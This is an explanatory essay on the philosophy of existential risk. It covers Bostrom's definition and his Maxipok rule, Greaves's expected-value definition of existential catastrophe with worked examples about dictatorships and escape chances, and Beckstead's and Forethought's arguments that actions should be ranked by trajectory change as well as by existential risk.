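# Existential risk as a yes-or-no category, or expected value lost

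## What is an existential risk, and what rule was built on it?

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other loss that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2002. Under his definition, a risk is either existential or not. Some philosophers think this distinction matters most to anyone who cares about the far future. Others think it distorts priorities, and would rather ask how much value an event would destroy, or an action would save, on average across the possible outcomes. The disagreement matters in practice because people who want to help future generations must decide whether preventing such catastrophes should come before everything else.

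### The definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a locality or all of humankind, and intensity is whether the harm is endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, because people can recover from it or cope with it. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. Such a risk, if it came to pass, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

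The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable risks. He added that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

In 2013 he reworded the definition to cover any risk that threatens either the premature end of intelligent life from Earth or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes a case he had discussed in 2002, in which a civilisation dies out on an astronomical timescale because it has used up the resources within its reach. Such a civilisation would have realised a good part of its potential, so its end would not be an existential catastrophe. The word "desirable" is more troublesome, because nobody can say which futures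 fall drastically short without some view about which futures are good.

Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes, which he renamed in 2013. The most obvious is extinction, originally called a "bang". A large asteroid could cause it, though he thought the asteroid would have to be more than one kilometre across, and probably between three and ten. In permanent stagnation, originally a "crunch", people survive but never reach advanced technology. For example, civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach, leaving none for the survivors.

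In a flawed realisation, or "shriek", humanity reaches advanced technology but achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable, as it might under an intolerant world government that nobody could remove. In subsequent ruination, or a "whimper", an advanced civilisation later loses the good prospects it had. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition among minds that run on computers. These minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent resources on play and other unproductive pursuits might lose ground to those that did not, until little that people now value remained.

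Because Bostrom measured loss against potential, a humanity that never developed advanced technology would count as having suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its members lived contentedly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that the destruction may be complete, as in extinction, or nearly complete, as in a collapse that leaves room for minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery. Ord deliberately left the thresholds vague. A companion post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, cites his remark that the definition leaves room for the value of animals and the environment. On that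 post's interpretation, the definition also covers humanity's descendants, not only *Homo sapiens*.

Other writers define existential risk differently. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report little consensus on a precise definition, although most scholars agree that a risk of human extinction qualifies. Some definitions also include the collapse of global civilisation, and others include futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. Vold and Harris found only one author who limited the term to extinction, although two other works in their bibliography describe that usage as the most common. They distinguish existential risks from the broader category of global catastrophic risks, such as a large pandemic, which may do terrible harm worldwide without ruining the prospects of nearly all later generations. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts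 of existential catastrophe*, writes that the notion is still not completely clear, and much of the difficulty is in defining "potential" precisely.

### Expected value

The case for putting these risks first rests on expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one health programme will certainly save 100 lives, while another has a 10 per cent chance of saving 2,000 and a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. The second programme has an expected value of 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 lives, twice that of the first.

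The same calculation works for the future as a whole. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and nothing otherwise, and the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent. The expected value is then 80 units. An action that cuts the probability to 19 per cent adds one unit. A war that raises it from 20 to 30 per cent removes ten, even if humanity rebuilds every city the war destroyed. Those ten units are the expected value lost, and any event can be assessed this way, whether or not it belongs to the existential category.

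### Why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), Bostrom's best-known use of this reasoning, begins with an argument for haste. Bostrom argues that the stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have outlined but not built, each star might power 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time, or about 10³⁸ human lives each century. Bostrom's more cautious estimate doesn't assume that a computer could house a person. It allows 10¹⁰ biological humans around an average star, or 10²³ in the supercluster, and on that estimate each second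 of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants the largest possible total of wellbeing should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress, although faster progress may seem the best way to increase that total. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future. Delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

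A simplified calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose a settled supercluster would yield value at a steady rate for a billion years. Arriving ten years late loses one hundred-millionth of the total. Cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point saves one hundredth of the total, or ten million years' worth. If the good period lasts several billion years, the same cut is worth an even longer delay.

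Safety beats speed by the same margin whether the stars could support 10³⁸ people or 10²³, because the margin depends on the length of the future and the length of the delay. The number of people does matter when comparing a small cut in existential risk with help for people alive today. If the future could hold 10²³ people at once, even a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chances outweighs, in expectation, any possible benefit to the present population. For the standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk therefore becomes "priority number one, two, three and four".

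(The phrase in Bostrom's title has since drifted. As the forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes, writers now typically use it for the cost of never expanding into space, whereas he coined it for the cost of expanding late.)

The argument applies to anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that value adds up across people and does not shrink merely because it lies in the future. Bostrom thought both conditions could be relaxed a little. The argument would still apply to someone who valued friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness, if some significant part of what she valued kept growing with the number of good lives.

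The argument loses much of its force on a person-affecting view, which holds that we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or who will come to exist. On this view, sudden extinction would be bad chiefly because it would cut short the lives in progress. Bostrom put the loss at an average of 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive, and judged it to be in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. But if some people alive today have even a 1 per cent chance of surviving, through medical advances, to enjoy a settled cosmos, they might have an astronomical amount to gain too. They would need the technology to arrive before they died, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh safety against speed in a way that a total utilitarian does not.

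Averting a catastrophe this century does not guarantee that humanity survives the next billion years, since another may come in the century after. The 2003 paper also leaves this problem open. The philosopher David Thorstad argued the point in *High Risk, Low Reward*, and a forum summary of his paper sets out the basic model. In it, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the chance of extinction in each century is the same, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r.

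If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk, while leaving later centuries' risk unchanged, raises it to five. If the risk is 1 per cent per century, the same change raises it from 99 to 100. The gain in both cases is one century's worth of value, which is large but not astronomical.

Bostrom's conclusion still holds if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and zero for the next million centuries, removing it adds about 200,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. The argument therefore depends on a view about value and on a forecast that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, with a much safer one to follow. The forecast has some support, because a civilisation spread over many star systems would be hard to destroy all at once. But such a civilisation would still be vulnerable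 to some risks, such as the physics disaster on Bostrom's 2002 list that would spread outwards at the speed of light.

### Maxipok

Bostrom stated his rule of action in 2002, the year before he published the calculation. The rule, which he named Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any future without an existential catastrophe, however good or mediocre it is otherwise. He argued briefly that the loss from such a catastrophe would be so enormous that reducing the risk should be the dominant consideration whenever one acts out of concern for humankind as a whole. In the 2003 paper, he explained how enormous the loss would be and why even the gains from faster progress are small by comparison.

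The rule follows from expected value in the earlier example, where the future is worth 100 units without an existential catastrophe and nothing with one. Its expected value is 100 times the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so maximising that probability also maximises expected value. Nobody has to work out how good the various surviving futures would be, and no reliable method exists for doing so. The equivalence is exact only because the example allows only two values.

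Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejected maximin here because no action can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case always includes extinction. A person following maximin would therefore choose whatever was most enjoyable on the assumption that the end was near. Someone following Maxipok would instead try to improve the odds that humanity has a future.

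He called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims besides preventing global disaster, but he thought it could help them get their priorities straight. He worried that people who wanted to do good would drift towards projects that felt rewarding, and reducing existential risks offers little of that reward because the risks cause no suffering until they strike.

The rule appeals most naturally to longtermists, who hold that effects on the long-term future matter greatly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, defines the strong form of this view as the claim that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is how they affect that future. The article argues against moving from this view to an exclusive focus on existential risk, though it describes the step as a natural one.

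### The concept, the quantity and the rule

People use "existential risk" to mean both a kind of event and a number, and with either meaning they often take for granted the rule built on it. Much of the debate goes more smoothly when people distinguish the event, the number and the rule.

Existential risk is a category of events that would end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the category without doubting that the events in it are dangerous. They object that the dominant approach to the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Their chapter looks for a better way to study the subject rather than a reason to abandon it.

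The size of the risk is the probability that such an event will happen. Bostrom thought in 2002 that it would be misguided to put this below 25 per cent, and Ord's estimate for the century ahead was one in six. A sceptic who put it at one in ten thousand would be using the same concept. The probability also depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules this out, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead could not yet be sure.

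The rule is Maxipok, and neither the concept of existential risk nor its estimated probability is enough to justify it. A person-affecting utilitarian may accept Bostrom's definition and his 25 per cent estimate and still refuse to put safety ahead of every other aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* keeps the concept and grants that reducing the risk remains important, but disputes the claim that longtermists should care about nothing else.

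Bostrom may never have made that claim. One reader of the forum post *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's shorter version of the case, complained that a heuristic cannot be false. The reader argued that any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, and that it should be judged by how often it gives a good one compared with other heuristics people might adopt. On this reading, the critics have refuted only the stronger thesis that the rule holds across nearly every important choice. The complaint is partly fair, since Bostrom hedged the rule in 2002. It fits less well with his advice a year later that utilitarians' first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

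The dispute is whether ranking actions by their effect on the probability of existential catastrophe is close enough to ranking them by expected value. It would be if futures divided sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, an assumption Forethought describes, because people could then do good only by shifting probability from the bad group to the good. The philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that surviving futures differ widely in value and that people today can influence which of them comes about. If he is right, a person who considers only existential risk will sometimes choose the worse action.

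## How much must be lost before a catastrophe counts as existential?

People need to know which events count as existential catastrophes before they can rank actions by their effect on existential risk. Extinction clearly counts, but neither Bostrom nor Ord gave an exact figure for how large any other loss of potential must be. Greaves tested several more precise definitions against imaginary cases. She prefers one that measures the loss in expected value, which requires someone to choose how large a loss must be to fall in the yes-or-no category.

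### Why extinction is too narrow

The simplest candidate for the threshold is the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. This is too broad in one respect, because it includes the distant, unavoidable end that Bostrom excluded with the word "premature". It also includes the case where humans slowly evolve into another species, which harms nobody. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, calls this the problem of good extinction, and imagines descendants millions of years from now who are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than people today. Greaves therefore limits the candidate to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

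A definition that counts only extinction leaves out disasters that worry people for the same reasons. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence for good. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the worst of the damage came when the regime took power. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would still use "extinction risk" for extinction itself, since everyone understands the phrase.

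Torres also describes a bad extinction that Bostrom's wording might miss. Someone copies the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer, and the copies become superintelligent, kill everyone and build a thriving civilisation among the stars. Intelligent life from Earth continues, and by some standards fulfils its potential. Torres would count the massacre as existential by defining the term around whichever populations we care about. Greaves allows that replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. This disagreement is about what is valuable, so rewording the definition cannot settle it.

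### Losses that people can confirm only afterwards

Under a broader definition, an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large share of the value of humanity's future, whether or not humanity goes extinct. But people could not tell at the time which events qualified. If a dictator used artificial intelligence to seize control of the world, the victims would call it an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, they would be wrong if the regime fell ten years later. They could still say that the takeover had created a grave existential risk, because the risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is, even if it never happens.

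Greaves also worries that seemingly harmless events could count as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road slightly alters the stranger's day, and through a long chain of small changes it can affect which people are later born. If one of those people founds a permanent dictatorship a century later, the helpful act has brought about the loss of most of the future's value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but does not think it is a decisive objection. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers, since refusing to help could just as easily have led to the same result.

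A definition could exclude the road crossing by requiring the harm to be part of the catastrophe itself, as the deaths were in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami. But that would also exclude extinction, because most of the loss from extinction comes in the centuries that follow. It would be better to require that the chain of causes be reasonably predictable. Once predictability matters, Greaves suggests, it is more natural to define the loss in terms of expected value from the start.

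### What "potential" turns out to mean

Most definitions, including Bostrom's and Ord's, refer to lost potential instead. Read most literally, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects that potential in this sense may never fall, because even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly. Anyone who dismisses this as too improbable to matter is judging potential by how probable futures are, rather than only by whether they are possible.

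Her more realistic case is a global dictatorship whose structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is therefore as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity's potential, read literally, hasn't fallen. Yet the concept of existential catastrophe should cover just this kind of event.

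Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar takeover to criticise Bostrom's definition. If the takeover does not count as existential because humanity might escape, the definition omits something people should try to avoid for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They concluded that potential isn't binary, since the regime reduces it without eliminating it.

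Ord considered another reading, on which humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves replies that many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are frightening because people would not act well after them, and a reading that assumes ideal conduct leaves out this danger. She concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Potential is then expected value, and she thinks using that term is less confusing.

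### The expected value definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". Greaves turns this into a formula. Let E be the expected value of the world as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

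E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)).

The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy, which is Greaves's measure of what humanity's future is worth. The threshold α is a fraction below 1. C counts as existential if it destroys more than that fraction of the expected value that extinction would destroy.

Comparing the loss with the loss from extinction leaves out value that does not depend on humanity. Suppose distant aliens will enjoy lives worth 1,000 units whatever happens here, and humanity's future adds an expected 100. A disaster that removes 94 units destroys less than 9 per cent of the total but 94 per cent of humanity's contribution. The formula uses the second figure.

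The comparison works only if extinction would be a great loss, as Greaves assumes for simplicity. If people expected humanity's future to be worse than no future, the right side of the inequality would be negative, and even an event that changed nothing would satisfy it. She accepts that anyone who doubts that extinction would be bad needs a different benchmark.

Greaves suggests 90 per cent for the threshold α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She calls this vagueness desirable because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. Ord's remarks about nearly complete destruction suggest a high threshold. In a reply to Linch (2021), *How would you define "existential risk?"*, the forum user MichaelA doubted that people's estimates of existential risk would change much if the threshold moved from 75 to 99 per cent. That is plausible if few possible disasters cause losses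 between those two figures.

The escape hatch example shows how much can depend on the choice in such cases. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and extinction is worth zero. The future will be worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts and 100 if it ends. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The table repeats this calculation for higher chances of escape.

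| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Share lost | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | about 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 33.5 | 66.5% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 62 | 38% | No | No |

The two thresholds give different answers when the chance of escape is between about 5 and 47 per cent. Hardly anyone could estimate the odds of overthrowing an unprecedented regime more precisely than that. People may therefore agree about the danger and what would be lost, but disagree about whether the takeover is existential because they chose different values of α.

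An event can also count as an existential catastrophe without leaving lasting damage. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, someone asked for past examples of existential catastrophes, or near ones. One reader suggested the Toba volcanic eruption, which the reader believed had left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Another doubted that it had destroyed most expected value, since humanity recovered. The reply was that if the eruption carried a certain probability of extinction, it temporarily removed the same proportion of the future's expected value. If that probability was 60 per cent, the eruption would have been an existential catastrophe under the lower threshold, even though humanity later recovered.

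### Discovering a catastrophe and causing one

Expected value depends on probabilities, which change when people learn things. If astronomers discovered a comet heading for the Earth, their estimate of the future's expected value would fall sharply, even though the discovery did not cause the danger. A definition based on what people expect therefore has to distinguish learning about a threat from the events that create it.

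In Greaves's case of Secret lock-in, a totalitarian regime has taken over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that the regime's AI technology has already made it impossible to remove. Greaves asks what would happen if the public found out. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the regime took power, and the discovery would only reveal it.

Suppose the public's evidence supports a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. With the same values as before, the expected value of the future is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5. There are two ways to calculate how the discovery would change this figure.

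Conditioning, the usual way to update on evidence, discards every possibility in which the discovery does not happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If people make the discovery, the regime is almost certainly permanent, so the expected value falls to about 5, a loss of roughly 94 per cent. A loss that large makes the discovery itself an existential catastrophe.

Under counterfactual imaging, we take each possibility in which the discovery does not happen and consider what it would have been like if it had. In 10 per cent of cases the regime is permanent, and would still be permanent if people found out. In the other 90 per cent it is not, and compelling evidence that it was permanent would simply be misleading. Leaving aside any effect the news might have on the resistance, the probability of a permanent regime therefore stays at 10 per cent and the expected value at 90.5, so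 on this method the discovery is not a catastrophe.

Philosophers use the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a fortune in a box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone. Taking only that box is good evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Greaves prefers imaging because an existential catastrophe should cause the loss, not merely be evidence of it. She doesn't think conditioning would lead to bad decisions, because people can't make the bad discovery less likely without also making themselves less likely to learn good news about the regime.

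Even with imaging, the answer depends on how people describe the event. On the public's evidence, "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value from 100 to 90.5, well short of either threshold, while "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 5. The definition supports Greaves's intuition that the takeover was the catastrophe only if the description includes the regime's permanence, which the public did not know.

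Cotton-Barratt and Ord specified objective probabilities so that discovering bad news would not count as a catastrophe, as one of them explained in the comments. A reader pointed out that people could otherwise protect expected value by refusing to investigate existential risks. Other readers doubted that objective probabilities exist. The same author suggested imagining the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign.

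Greaves also considers objective chances. These cannot be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1 and nothing ever changes the future's expected value. They would have to resemble the chances people use to describe politics and human behaviour, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. But biology, psychology and social science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which should supply the chances.

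Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which are those that a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person can work them out. These also have an awkward consequence, because if everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship began that year, it does not count as an existential catastrophe relative to 2023. Its occurrence no longer changes anyone's probabilities by then. Greaves replies that people can evaluate the event using the evidence available before it happened. She admits that someone more troubled by this problem might reasonably choose objective chances instead.

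### Existential eucatastrophe

Expected value can also rise sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event existential hope. Their main example is the origin of life on Earth, and settling space might be a future one. Greaves suggests that for an event to count, the increase should be at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future.

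The idea makes it easier to describe an escape from the regime. When the regime takes over with a 1 per cent chance of escape, expected value drops from 100 to 5.95. If people then overthrow it, expected value returns to 100. We can call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe, without deciding in retrospect that the takeover was never that serious. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that if the hope of escape disappears instead, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe.

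Their last point depends on how bad life is under the regime. If the dictatorship is worth 5 units, losing a 1 per cent chance of escape lowers expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of 16 per cent. If it is worth 0.1, losing that chance lowers expected value from about 1.1 to 0.1, a loss of 91 per cent, because most of the remaining value depended on escape.

The same action often both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. With a 30 per cent chance of escape, the expected value under the regime is 33.5. Success would raise it to 100, while certain failure would lower it to 5, a loss of 85 per cent. At α = 50 per cent, success is a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe, so anyone who improves the odds of escape makes the eucatastrophe more likely and the catastrophe less likely. Greaves notes that the two aims differ when a good outcome is already almost certain. If the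 chance of escape were 99 per cent, failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would add less than one unit of expected value.

A large loss of expected value may also not count as an existential catastrophe, because people do not usually call a failure to act an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth is clearly an event, but never founding one is harder to place at a particular time, even if the expected value lost is just as large. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to speak of a missed eucatastrophe than of a catastrophe that lasts for billions of years while nothing happens.

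### When most of the value rests on a small chance

An event can destroy most of the future's expected value even if it probably makes no difference to how valuable the future turns out to be. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future will be worth 10,000 units, perhaps because humanity settles the galaxy, and a 99 per cent chance that it will be worth 10. Its expected value is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 units. If an event then rules out settlement and leaves 10 units for certain, the loss is 99.9 units, or about 91 per cent. That counts as existential even under the stricter threshold, although the future would probably have been worth 10 units anyway.

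A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* objected that an improbable but extremely valuable outcome can dominate expected value, yet an event that merely rules it out hardly seems like a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had exactly such situations in mind. According to the reply, humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy and going further, but losing that chance would be a catastrophe if much of the future's expected value depends on it. The concept should also include a permanent halt to progress, according to the same reply, even if billions of people go on to live good lives.

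The reply is persuasive about how Bostrom uses the term, but the reader was also right that "catastrophe" suggests something different. If the takeover leaves a narrow escape hatch, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of losing almost everything it would have had. If settlement is ruled out, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of losing an enormous amount and a 99 per cent chance of losing nothing. A definition based on actual losses would give the takeover a 99 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe and the loss of settlement a 1 per cent chance. Under the expected value definition, both events are existential catastrophes, because they reduce expected value by 94 and 91 per cent.

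People who accept expected value should accept this result, because the large payoff compensates for its low probability. Greaves allows people who reject expected value to use their own way of evaluating uncertain prospects in the definition. Someone who looked only at the median outcome would find no loss, since the median is 10 both before and after. The loss would be smaller, but not zero, under a less extreme rule that gave less weight to small chances of large gains. The case therefore tests the theory of choice behind the definition more than the threshold.

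### What the cut-off adds

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life then returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as that from extinction, but Greaves would exclude the case because the disasters that worry people in practice have lasting effects.

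Permanence is also hard to apply strictly. Torres objects that a disaster which crippled civilisation for billions of years would not count as existential if civilisation eventually recovered. Vasco Grilo, in a forum post about Greaves's paper, welcomes the permanence condition because he thinks another intelligent species might evolve after human extinction. He estimates only a 0.05 per cent chance that an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago would be existential, even if it killed every human. He assumes that a replacement species would take 132 million years to evolve on average and would have a billion years in which to appear. He bases the 132-million-year average on the single interval between that impact and the present, which is very thin evidence for how often intelligence evolves.

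Using a fraction as the threshold creates a different problem, which Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in a reply to Linch. After one existential catastrophe, so little may be left that losing most of it hardly matters. In the bleaker dictatorship, closing the escape hatch destroys 91 per cent of the remaining expected value and so counts as existential, but the loss is only one unit. A war that lowered humanity's prospects from 100 to 60 would destroy 40 units but would not count as existential under either of Greaves's thresholds. Stein-Perlman thought a precise definition might require a fall of at least one standard deviation in humanity's expectations, though he saw little use for one. He preferred to drop the category and talk about expected value directly.

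In another reply, William Kiely proposed an absolute threshold. A catastrophe would count as existential only if it left humanity unable to reach some enormous but fixed amount of value. For illustration, he set this at 10³⁰ units, where a year of a very happy person's life is worth about one unit. Small losses after a first catastrophe would not qualify, since humanity would already be below the threshold. Very large losses above the threshold, such as a fall from 10³⁵ units to 10³¹, would not qualify either.

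A commenter on the 2015 paper argued that people should rarely need the expected value definition, because "extinction" is concrete and "potential" is easier to apply. One forecasting team's experience gives some reason to doubt that potential is easier to apply. Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, recalls that a team writing forecasting questions wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but struggled to specify what would count as destroying humanity's long-term potential. Expected value doesn't give forecasters the checkable result they need either, but it does make clear what they would have to estimate.

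Greaves's definition is the best available account of existential catastrophe as a yes-or-no category. It covers extinction, permanent collapse and a dictatorship that people have a small chance of escaping, because each involves a large loss of expected value. But somebody has to choose how large the loss must be. If that cut-off, α, is set at 50 per cent, a permanent loss of 51 units out of 100 is existential and a loss of 49 is not.

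*Beyond Existential Risk* asks why people who already count disasters other than extinction as existential should consider only drastic losses. Its proposed alternative has a far lower cut-off, covering events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent. Both sides can measure losses on the same scale, but they disagree about whether drawing a line near the top helps people choose what to do.

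## What goes wrong when actions are ranked by existential risk alone?

An action can improve the long-term future without making an existential catastrophe less likely, and people who rank actions by existential risk alone give that improvement no weight. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) traced this omission to one step in the case for Maxipok. He agreed that the far future matters most and thought that work against specific existential risks was promising, but he doubted that Bostrom had shown such work to be the best way to help.

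### The gap in the astronomical waste argument

Beckstead set out the argument in six steps:

1. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomically great.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If the future has that much expected value, what matters most is maximising humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by amounts that are not ridiculously small.
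5. If what matters most is humanity's long-term potential, and some actions reduce existential risk by such amounts, then the best action depends mainly on how much our actions reduce existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best action depends mainly on how much our actions reduce existential risk.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. It would be true if reducing existential risk were the most effective way to increase humanity's potential, but they give no reason to think so. Bostrom had compared safety with faster progress and with help for people alive today, but not with other ways of permanently changing the future.

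Beckstead argued that the size of a problem is only weak evidence about where to spend effort. Extinction is obviously a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but people also need to know how much they can do about each problem and how many others are already working on it. Suppose the future is worth 100 units. One project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, while another makes the whole future one millionth better. Each adds 0.0001 units of expected value, even though extinction would be a million times worse than missing the improvement. If the second project costs half as much, it is the better use of money.

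Beckstead compared the world's development trajectory to a set of graphs showing, for example, wealth, happiness, scientific knowledge or how well things are going overall over time. A trajectory change alters the course of development, while faster progress makes the same developments happen sooner. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change and losing a well-loved species of dolphin as a very small one. Later writers often use "trajectory change" only for changes that are not existential catastrophes.

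Beckstead's historical examples show the difference between speed and direction. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly sped things up. The particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have produced a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to amend. Beckstead's argument depends on whether any such change could last for millions of years, which these examples don't settle.

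Beckstead proposed replacing the last three steps of Bostrom's argument with the claim that some of our actions can be expected to change the world's trajectory by amounts that are not ridiculously small, so the best action depends mainly on how our actions change that trajectory. Existential catastrophes are trajectory changes, so this claim is weaker than Bostrom's and more likely to be true, but it is also less useful as advice. Bostrom complained in an emailed reply that one could go on weakening the principle until it amounted to doing whatever is best. He thought the concept of existential risk was useful to the extent that likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad, and Beckstead agreed that whether they do is a key question.

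Beckstead thought the argument gave some support to broad efforts, such as better education and better political systems, because nobody can predict which small events will have lasting effects. Bostrom pointed out that Maxipok doesn't require narrow projects such as asteroid defence. Better education might also be the best way to reduce existential risk. The disagreement is therefore about what people should be trying to achieve, and either aim could justify the same work.

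### Two ways to gain expected value

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give a formula that separates the two kinds of benefit. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the expected value of the future if none does. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is P × K. Write x for the action someone is considering and b for a baseline in which they simply waste the time or money. The gain from the action is then

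PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term on the right, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the future's baseline value. The other term, Px(Kx − Kb), is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

Suppose humanity has a baseline 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 100 units if humanity avoids it. The table compares three imaginary projects.

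| Project | P | K | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vaccine stockpile | 82% | 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Arms treaty | 81% | 102 | 1 | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| Fairer world constitution | 80% | 104 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Someone following Maxipok would choose the stockpile and put the constitution last. Someone maximising expected value would do the reverse.

The split is partly a matter of convention. The treaty improves both P and K, and 0.02 units of its gain come from the two improvements together. The formula counts that amount as trajectory impact, but one could equally well count it as existential impact without changing the total.

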